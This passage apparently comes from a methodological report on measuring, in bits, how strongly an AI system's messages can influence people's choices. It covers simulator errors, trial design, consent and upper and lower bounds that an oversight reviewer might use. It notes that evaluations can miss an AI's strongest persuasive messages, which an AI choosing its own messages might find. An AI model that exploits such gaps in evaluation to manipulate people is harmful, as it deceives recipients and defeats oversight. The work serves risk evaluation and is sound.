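Biologists have run into this problem when measuring how well cells detect chemical signals. Earlier estimates pooled many cells and put the capacity at about 1 to 1.5 bits, which suggested that cells could barely tell whether a signal was present. Goetz, Akl and Dixit (2024), in *The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations*, separated cells by internal state. For two signaling pathways, the pooled estimate was about 1 bit, but most individual cells did better,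 and many approached the 2-bit maximum set by the number of doses. Recordings of the same cells at successive doses confirmed this for one pathway. *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision* reports that the capacity of a single yeast cell can exceed 3 bits.

A cell's response always depends on its own state, so it makes sense to account for that state when measuring how well the cell detects a signal. But if an AI knows nothing about a recipient's state, differences between people are noise, and the figure pooled across recipients is the right one. The AI can use those differences as information only if it can observe them.

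This also affects how much variation a simulation should have. Suppose people's usual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's answer varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15. The variances add, so answers across the sample have a standard deviation of 25. If a message moves everyone's answer by 5 points, the capacity is 0.0072 bits for an AI that knows nothing about its recipients. For an AI that knows each person's usual answer, the capacity is 0.020 bits, because only the day-to-day variation hides the effect.

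Simulated answers with a standard deviation of 15, or 60% of the human figure, would therefore overstate the first AI's influence but be about right for the second. A survey that asks each person once can't separate the two kinds of variation. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly, as the biologists did with their cells.

### Messages nobody tested

An analyst who tests only some of the messages an AI could write will probably miss the strongest ones and underestimate the capacity. In the earlier example, the real effects of 1,000 messages had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best pair had a capacity of 0.027 bits. If the analyst chose 50 of these messages at random and measured them perfectly, the gap between the highest and lowest effects would typically be 13.5 points, which gives a capacity of 0.013 bits. With 10 messages, the gap would typically be 9.2 points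 and the capacity 0.006 bits.

Adding simulated messages to the comparison reduces this understatement, but the search introduces overstatement. Both effects raise the estimated capacity, and only new data from people can show how much of the increase is real.

Texts that are better than any in the data are a harder problem. In the comparison of AI with elite debaters, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 points and the debaters by 8.3. An analyst who assumed that no text could move opinions more than the debaters did would have understated the AI's influence in bits by a factor of about 2.4. A model fitted to the debaters' conversations might have extrapolated correctly to the AI's longer, faster replies, but the analyst could not have confirmed this from the data.

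### Outcomes that record too little

Recording whether people agree, instead of how strongly, loses information even with the best cutoff. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, a cutoff in the middle of the scale lowers the capacity from 0.0072 to 0.0046 bits. If the analyst records only an action that people take when their support is at least two standard deviations above average, the capacity is about 0.0009 bits. The two lower figures are correct for the recorded outcomes, but they understate the AI's influence on opinions.

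An estimate can miss nearly all of a text's influence if it measures the wrong outcome. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reexamined an experiment by Andre and colleagues with 4,003 Americans. Some participants read that 79% of Americans want people in their country to do something about global warming. The message changed beliefs about what other people think and do by 0.351 standard deviations, or about 0.022 bits. Intentions to speak out changed by only 0.007 standard deviations, or about 0.00001 bits, so an analyst who recorded only intentions would have concluded that the message had no effect.

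Stopping measurement too early can also understate the capacity if the influence grows over time. In the example of growing reliance with eight actions and no decay, a model fitted to first encounters gives a ceiling of 0.15 bits, while the ceiling after 100 rounds is 1.96 bits. When persuasion fades, an early measurement overstates the later influence.

### Simulators that miss the wording

A simulator can also understate influence by giving nearly the same answer to messages that affect people differently. Jung and An had language models predict which of two headlines for the same article would get more clicks, using 2,892 pairs with a clear winner. When asked directly, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 53.7% of the time, so an analyst who used it to find the strongest headlines would be choosing almost at random. Training on click records raised Qwen's accuracy to 86.5%. The much stronger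 Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1% without such training.

Jung and An also cite work by Persson and colleagues in which the raw output of language models recovered 39% of the effect in the Upworthy tests. Measured in bits, that is about 15%, so a true capacity of 0.0072 bits would appear as 0.0011. But another study they cite found that simulated readers overstate the effects of rewriting a headline. The direction of the error seems to depend on the simulator and the change in wording.

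Reversing a message's argument is a stronger test than paraphrasing it. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, reversed arguments in texts from a 62-country climate experiment. Reversing the argument about scientific consensus lowered GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the text's effect on belief in climate change by 4.5 points. It lowered the estimated effect on people's actions by only 1.3 points, whereas removing the argument's force without reversing it raised that estimate by 3.5 points. For actions, the predictions didn't consistently follow what the text argued.

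Checking whether individual answers are realistic does not reveal this problem. In the same study, three small language models predicted individual answers with errors only 7% larger than those of simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in predicting the effects of the messages were about twice as large as the regressions'. When Li and Ji chose prompts for the realism of the individual answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

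The simulator's refusals can remove the most influential messages from the comparison. In the earlier example, the recipient acts with probability 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60, depending on which of three messages they receive. If the simulator refuses to respond to the last one, perhaps because the text is manipulative, the estimated capacity falls from 0.029 to 0.0073 bits.

### Comparing and combining the errors

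The sizes in this table come from the examples above and would be different for other response rates, samples and messages.

| Error | Usual direction | Example (true → estimated, in bits) | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated effects | Overstatement | 0.0072 → 0.023 | Simulated gaps are larger than gaps measured in people |
| Too little variation | Overstatement | 0.0072 → 0.015–0.026 | Simulated people give nearly identical answers |
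| Too few answers | Overstatement | 0 → 0.14 | The estimate stays above 0 when the message labels are shuffled |
| Searching noisy estimates | Overstatement | 0 → 0.027 | The winning messages do worse with new people |
| Pooling opposite groups | Understatement | 0.53 → 0 | A message has opposite effects in different groups |
| Untested messages | Understatement | 0.027 → 0.013 | New messages keep beating the old ones in fresh tests |
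| Coarse outcomes | Understatement | 0.0072 → 0.0009 | A finer record shows a larger effect |
| Short time span | Understatement if reliance grows | 1.96 → 0.15 (ceilings) | People follow the advice more as they keep using the AI |
| Ignored wording | Understatement | 0.0072 → 0.0011 | Reversing the argument barely changes the prediction |
| Refusals | Understatement | 0.029 → 0.0073 | Answers are missing for the most manipulative texts |

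Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose an AI's strongest pair of messages moves people by 17.9 points, a capacity of 0.023 bits, but the analyst tests only a milder pair that moves them by 10 points. If the simulator overstates the milder pair's effect as 17.9 points, the capacity estimate is correct. If the analyst then corrects the simulator but doesn't look for stronger messages, the estimate falls to 0.0072 bits, less than a third of the true value.

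Something similar seems to have happened when Shao and colleagues simulated the global-warming experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the simulation, the message changed intentions by 0.028 standard deviations, close enough to the human effect of 0.007 to pass an agreement test they had specified in advance. A model unaffected by the message would also have passed, because the human effect was so close to zero.

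The agreement didn't extend to beliefs, which changed by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.351 in people. If intentions changed only through beliefs, each standard deviation of belief change shifted intentions by 0.43 standard deviations in the simulation and about 0.02 in people. The human ratio is imprecise, but Li and Ji found a similar pattern, with a correlation between belief and action of 0.11 in people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. Correcting only the simulated change in beliefs would raise the simulated effect on intentions to about 0.15 standard deviations, more than 20 times the human estimate.

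## Checking an estimate against people and reporting it

Capacity is a maximum over messages, so a trial can only give a lower bound on it. If one pair of messages moves real recipients by 10 percentage points, the AI has at least that much influence. If the pair moves nobody, another pair still might. An upper bound requires an assumption about every untested message.

Tests of other AI abilities have the same limitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds, because evaluators can't tell whether they have seen its best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.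 *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this limitation well known and compares it to an older result about perception, that a judge can certify that two percepts differ but not that they are the same. Likewise, a trial that finds no difference between two messages shows only that any difference is probably too small for that trial to detect.

### Establishing a floor

The response model is useful for deciding which messages to test:

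1. Search the model for the two messages with the largest predicted gap, and write down the pair, the outcome and the analysis before collecting any data.
2. Assign new people at random to one of the two messages and record what they do.
3. Compute the gap between the two groups and its 95% confidence interval.
4. Convert the lower end of the interval, g, into bits with the earlier formula for a gap, 1 − h((1 − g)/2).

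The usual sample-size formula shows how many people this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% significance level, each message needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of acting. For the recipient in the opening example, who acts with probability 0.55 or 0.45, n is about 390, so 400 people per message is a reasonable target. Halving the gap to 5 points would require about four times as many.

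A sample large enough to detect a gap may still be too small to measure it precisely. Suppose 400 people read each message, and 55% of one group act and 45% of the other. The standard error of the gap is 3.5 points, and the confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 16.9 points. The low end of that interval gives a floor of about 0.0007 bits, a tenth of the 0.0072 bits that a gap of exactly 10 points gives. With the same shares and 2,200 people per message, the floor would be 0.0036 bits.

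Researchers can save money by having each recipient take part in more than one conversation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the four experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so 1,000 conversations with repeat participants provide less information than 1,000 conversations with different people, and the confidence interval has to allow for that.

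Converting the interval for the gap works better than using a general interval for mutual information. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that hold for any probabilities and any sample size. For 800 people, two messages and a yes/no outcome, its simplest formula gives a margin of more than ±1 bit, which is useless because the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit in this case. Even with 100,000 samples, that formula gave an interval of −0.047 to 0.256 bits for a true value of 0.105 bits. A refined version that uses the observed frequencies narrowed the interval to between 0.053 and 0.157 bits.

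High mutual information is also hard to certify when outcomes have very many categories, as with free text. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information that holds for every possible distribution needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the bound. Doubling the sample raises the highest bound anyone could certify by only 2 bits.

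Testing several pairs and reporting the best one brings back the bias from searching noisy estimates. Ten messages make 45 pairs. With 400 people per message, a standard correction for that many comparisons widens the margin on each gap from 6.9 to about 11.5 points, so an observed gap of 10 points would no longer give a floor above zero. Choosing a pair with one group of people and measuring it with a second group is usually better.

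An analyst can't use the simulator instead of the trial to set the floor. In a large replication by Cui and colleagues, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation, depending on the model (cited in Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*).

### Consent, harmless outcomes and debriefing

People in such a trial should know beforehand that they may read text written to influence them, and that they can stop at any time. Telling them which way the text is meant to influence them might change how they respond. Researchers can withhold that information if participants agree to learn some details only afterwards and an ethics board approves.

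Neither option in the decision should harm the person or anyone else. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good model because participants made a real choice about money but could give away only a bonus they had just received. A lower bound measured on such a choice doesn't carry over to a high-stakes choice, such as whether to stop taking a medicine, where people may be harder or easier to persuade.

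Someone also has to read the messages before participants see them, because a search can select any message that works on the simulator, including false or cruel ones. Removing those messages probably lowers the lower bound, but the bound is still valid.

In the debriefing, researchers explain what the messages were for, correct anything misleading and let people withdraw their data. Debriefing can undo the messages' effect, so researchers measuring how long influence lasts have to wait until after the last follow-up to do it. Leaving people misinformed for months would be hard to justify, so long trials should use only accurate messages.

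### Using the shortfall to correct the model

Suppose the simulator predicted a gap of 17.9 points between two messages and the trial found 10, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 16.9. Multiplying the simulator's other predictions by 10/17.9, or 0.56, would be an unreliable correction. The interval means the right factor for this pair could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.94. The analyst also chose the pair by searching for a large predicted gap, so part of the shortfall comes from that selection. Applying the same factor to messages the search didn't pick would overcorrect them.

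Testing some randomly chosen messages as well gives a correction that applies more widely. The analyst can then fit a line, measured effect = a + b × predicted effect, and use it for messages that people haven't seen. Hullman and colleagues also describe a more flexible method, which estimates how the simulator's average error depends on features of the message and the recipient, then subtracts the expected error from each prediction. This could correct a simulator that overestimates the effect of emotional appeals but not factual ones. The method needs enough human data to avoid fitting noise.

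Random selection also lets researchers estimate a prompt's accuracy on a whole list of situations. They define a finite list, collect human answers for a random sample of it, and use one part of the sample to choose the prompt and another to measure its accuracy. Hullman and colleagues credit this design to Manning and Horton and note that it works even if the language model has memorized some of the situations.

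The corrected model may select a different pair of messages, which then needs its own test on new people. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their steering system this way, on people whose data had not been used to fit the network.

### Adding simulated answers to a trial

Simulated answers can also make a trial more precise without biasing it. The analyst has the simulator predict how each participant will respond to the message they receive, using only information collected beforehand. The analyst also gets predictions for a larger pool of people from the same population who never take part. For each message, the estimated probability of acting is

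p̂ = Ȳ + λ (F_pool − F_trial),

where Ȳ is the share of participants who acted, F_trial is the average prediction for those participants, and F_pool is the average prediction for the pool. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. This is one of several estimators that van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, explain, and their paper *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* shows that the family can stay unbiased even in small samples.

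In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who acted | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Average prediction for the participants | 70% | 41% | 29 |
| Average prediction for the pool | 68% | 42% | 26 |
| Combined estimate | 55% | 44.5% | 10.5 |

The simulator greatly exaggerates the gap, but this doesn't bias the result, because only the difference between its two averages enters the formula. The average prediction was slightly higher for the people who received message 1 than for the pool, which suggests that the group happened to include too many people inclined to act, so the formula slightly lowers the group's share. Participants and pool come from the same population, so the adjustment averages zero over repeated trials, however wrong the simulator is.

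The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between predictions and real answers among people who received the same message. With the best λ and a large pool, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². If λ is fixed at 1 and predictions vary as much as real answers, the predictions make the estimate less precise whenever ρ is below 0.5. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, get the ρ² reduction without a separate pool by including the predictions in an ordinary regression.

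In practice, correlations tend to be low. Arbour and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to predict individual answers in two experiments with 600 people each, from detailed profiles based on 500 earlier survey questions. ρ was 0.13 in an experiment about organ donation and 0.37 in one about green energy, which reduced the variance by 2% and 14%. Fixing λ at 1 instead raised the variance by 36% and 8%, respectively. Filling in each person's missing answer with a simulated one was worse still. In the green energy experiment, it gave an effect of −0.20, when the effect measured in people was +0.25.

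A 14% cut in variance would raise the floor in the 800-person trial from 0.0007 to about 0.0009 bits. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains, including a study in which 100,000 simulated decisions added the equivalent of at most 1,275 people to a human sample of 10,000. An older method, adjusting for each person's past behavior, may help more. In an experiment on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that it reduced the variance by 15.5%, compared with 1.3% for a language model's prediction. The equivalent in a persuasion trial is asking people for their view before they read the message.

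The guide by van Loon and Kanopka gives a more favorable example, but it uses artificial data in which ρ is about 0.6 to 0.8. In that example, the estimator above lowers the standard error from 0.133 to 0.103. Even with predictions this good, the designs the guide compares spend at least 95% of the budget on human answers, which cost $5 each, while predictions cost one cent each.

Another estimator in the guide uses two predictions for each person, one per message, and lowers the standard error to 0.096. It requires predictions that don't depend on which message the person received. The example's code breaks this rule by building both predictions from the person's answer to the assigned message, so the estimator centers on about 0.15 when the true effect is 0.30. Analysts can avoid this mistake by generating and saving all predictions before they assign the messages.

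### When simulated answers can stand alone

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, describe the conditions that must hold for simulated answers to replace human ones entirely. The first is that the model's training data must not include the situations the researcher wants to generalize to. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so in practice researchers must use models with documented data or study situations newer than the model.

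The other condition is that the simulator's errors must not distort the quantity of interest. For a text channel, the errors must not depend on the message. If the simulator overstates the probability of acting by 5 points after both messages, the gap between them is still right, but if it overstates it by 5 after one and understates it by 5 after the other, the gap is wrong by 10. High accuracy doesn't rule out such distortion. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

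Checking this condition requires human answers to the messages being studied, and an analyst who has those answers no longer needs a simulator to replace them. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept unadjusted simulations for exploration, such as choosing which messages to test, but not for confirming an effect. For confirmation, they recommend methods like the estimator above, which need a human sample from the same population as the simulated one and a simulator that was not trained on the trial's data. They also caution that by the time researchers have enough human answers to measure the simulator's errors reliably, those answers may be sufficient on their own.

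### Why a general ceiling is too loose

One way to look for a ceiling is to ask how far the capacity can change when the response model is slightly wrong. Suppose the model's outcome distribution for every message is within κ of the truth in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. For a yes/no outcome, κ is simply the largest error in the probability of yes. The estimated capacity then differs from the true one by at most

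2 [κ log₂(|Y| − 1) + h(κ)] bits,

where |Y| is the number of outcomes and κ is no larger than 1 − 1/|Y|.

The proof uses an inequality from quantum information theory that also applies to ordinary probabilities. In *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, Audenaert proves that the entropies of two distributions at distance κ differ by at most the expression in brackets. Mutual information is one entropy minus another, and each can be off by at most that amount, so the bound includes a factor of 2. If this bound holds for every mix of messages, it also holds for the maximum mutual information.

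With κ = 0.05 and two outcomes, the margin is 2h(0.05), or 0.57 bits. An estimate of 0.0072 bits would then have a ceiling of 0.58 bits, about 80 times as high. To shrink the margin to the size of the estimate, the analyst would need to know every probability to within about 0.03 percentage points, which would take roughly 13 million people per message.

The margin is wide because the inequality has to cover probabilities near 0 and 1, where entropy changes steeply. Moving a probability from 0 to 0.05 changes the entropy by 0.29 bits, but moving it from 0.50 to 0.55 changes it by 0.0072. An analyst who knows the probabilities are near one half can get a much tighter bound. If the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45 and each is within 0.05 of the truth, the worst case is 0.60 and 0.40, which gives 0.029 bits. This bound covers only the messages the analyst has measured.

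The general margin widens as the number of outcomes grows. For an answer from 0 to 100, it is 1.24 bits at κ = 0.05. Leung and Smith (2008), in *Continuity of quantum channel capacities*, show that no such margin exists with unlimited outcomes, because channels can become arbitrarily similar while their capacities stay a fixed distance apart. A text channel could also behave this way. Suppose a recipient ignores the AI 99% of the time and otherwise does whichever of N things it names. This channel is within 0.01 of having no influence, but its capacity is 0.01 × log₂ N bits, which grows without limit as N increases.

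### What could justify a tighter ceiling

A useful ceiling needs a structural assumption, one that limits what any message could do. For a yes/no action, the simplest is a range that the probability of acting never leaves:

| Lowest and highest probability of acting | Capacity at most (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0072 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.11 |
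| 0 to 1 | 1 |

The position of the range matters as well as its width. As with the rarely clicked headlines, a gap near 0 carries more information than an equally wide gap near 0.5, so a range of 0 to 0.20 allows about four times as many bits as a range of 0.40 to 0.60.

The best justification for the range is a mechanism that enforces it. Suppose an operator shows the AI's message to a randomly chosen 20% of recipients and a fixed text to the rest, and half of those who see the fixed text act. Across all recipients, the probability of acting then stays between 0.40 and 0.60 whatever the AI writes. If the record also shows who saw the AI's message, the limit is 0.2 bits. A cap on reliance works similarly if compliance with the cap doesn't depend on the message.

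If the list of permitted answers is short, researchers can test them all. The low-bandwidth Oracle has 32 answers, so testing each on 400 people would take 12,800 people for a single question. Researchers can then calculate the ceiling from the confidence limits on the highest and lowest probabilities, widened to allow for 32 comparisons, without assuming anything about untested messages.

Past experience with persuasion is a weaker justification for a range. A range based on the best human persuaders would have failed when AI outperformed elite debaters, and a range based on one AI may not hold for the next. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

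A random sample of messages doesn't justify a range either. If none of 59 randomly chosen messages has an effect above some threshold, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the messages do. But the AI needs only one or two such messages, and a list of 1,000 could still contain dozens.

Extrapolating from the sample depends on how common extreme effects are. In the earlier example, where effects follow a bell curve, the typical gap between the best and worst of 1,000 messages is 19 points. Among a million, it would be 29 points, which gives 0.062 bits. But a bell curve fitted to short messages might not apply to long conversations.

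A thorough search for stronger messages may justify a ceiling if the concern is a person using an AI to sway others. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can in principle assess misuse by people if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous behavior out of the system, for instance because they can train it specifically for the task. By the same reasoning, if a well-funded team fails to find stronger messages, a less capable attacker would probably fail too. This doesn't work if the AI chooses its own messages, because it might find some that the evaluators missed.

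### What to report

A single number hides most of what a reader needs to judge the estimate. The table lists what a complete account should state, with entries for an invented trial based on the opening example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Messages | One text of up to 300 words; the model searched 1,000 candidates, and the two tested texts are attached |
| Outcome | Whether the person gives a £1 bonus to charity |
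| Time span | Same day |
| Recipients | 800 British adults, 400 per message; the AI knows nothing about them |
| Source of the response model | Simulated answers, with the model version and prompts attached |
| Measured errors | Predicted gap of 17.9 points; measured gap of 10 (95% interval 3.1 to 16.9) |
| Estimate | 0.0072 bits per recipient |
| Floor | 0.0007 bits, from the lower end of the interval |
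| Ceiling | 0.029 bits if no message moves the probability of acting outside 0.40 to 0.60; otherwise 1 bit |

Suppose the reviewer from the opening section restricts systems above 0.01 bits per recipient. The reviewer could restrict the system if the floor were above that limit, or approve it if the ceiling were below the limit and the reviewer accepted the assumption. Here the limit lies between the floor and the ceiling, so the trial doesn't settle whether to approve the system, even though the estimate is under the limit. To approve it, the reviewer would have to believe that no permitted message could move the probability of acting more than about 6 points from one half. The measured interval alone allows a gap of up to 17 points between the two tested messages, so the reviewer would need a larger trial as well as a reason to trust the assumption.
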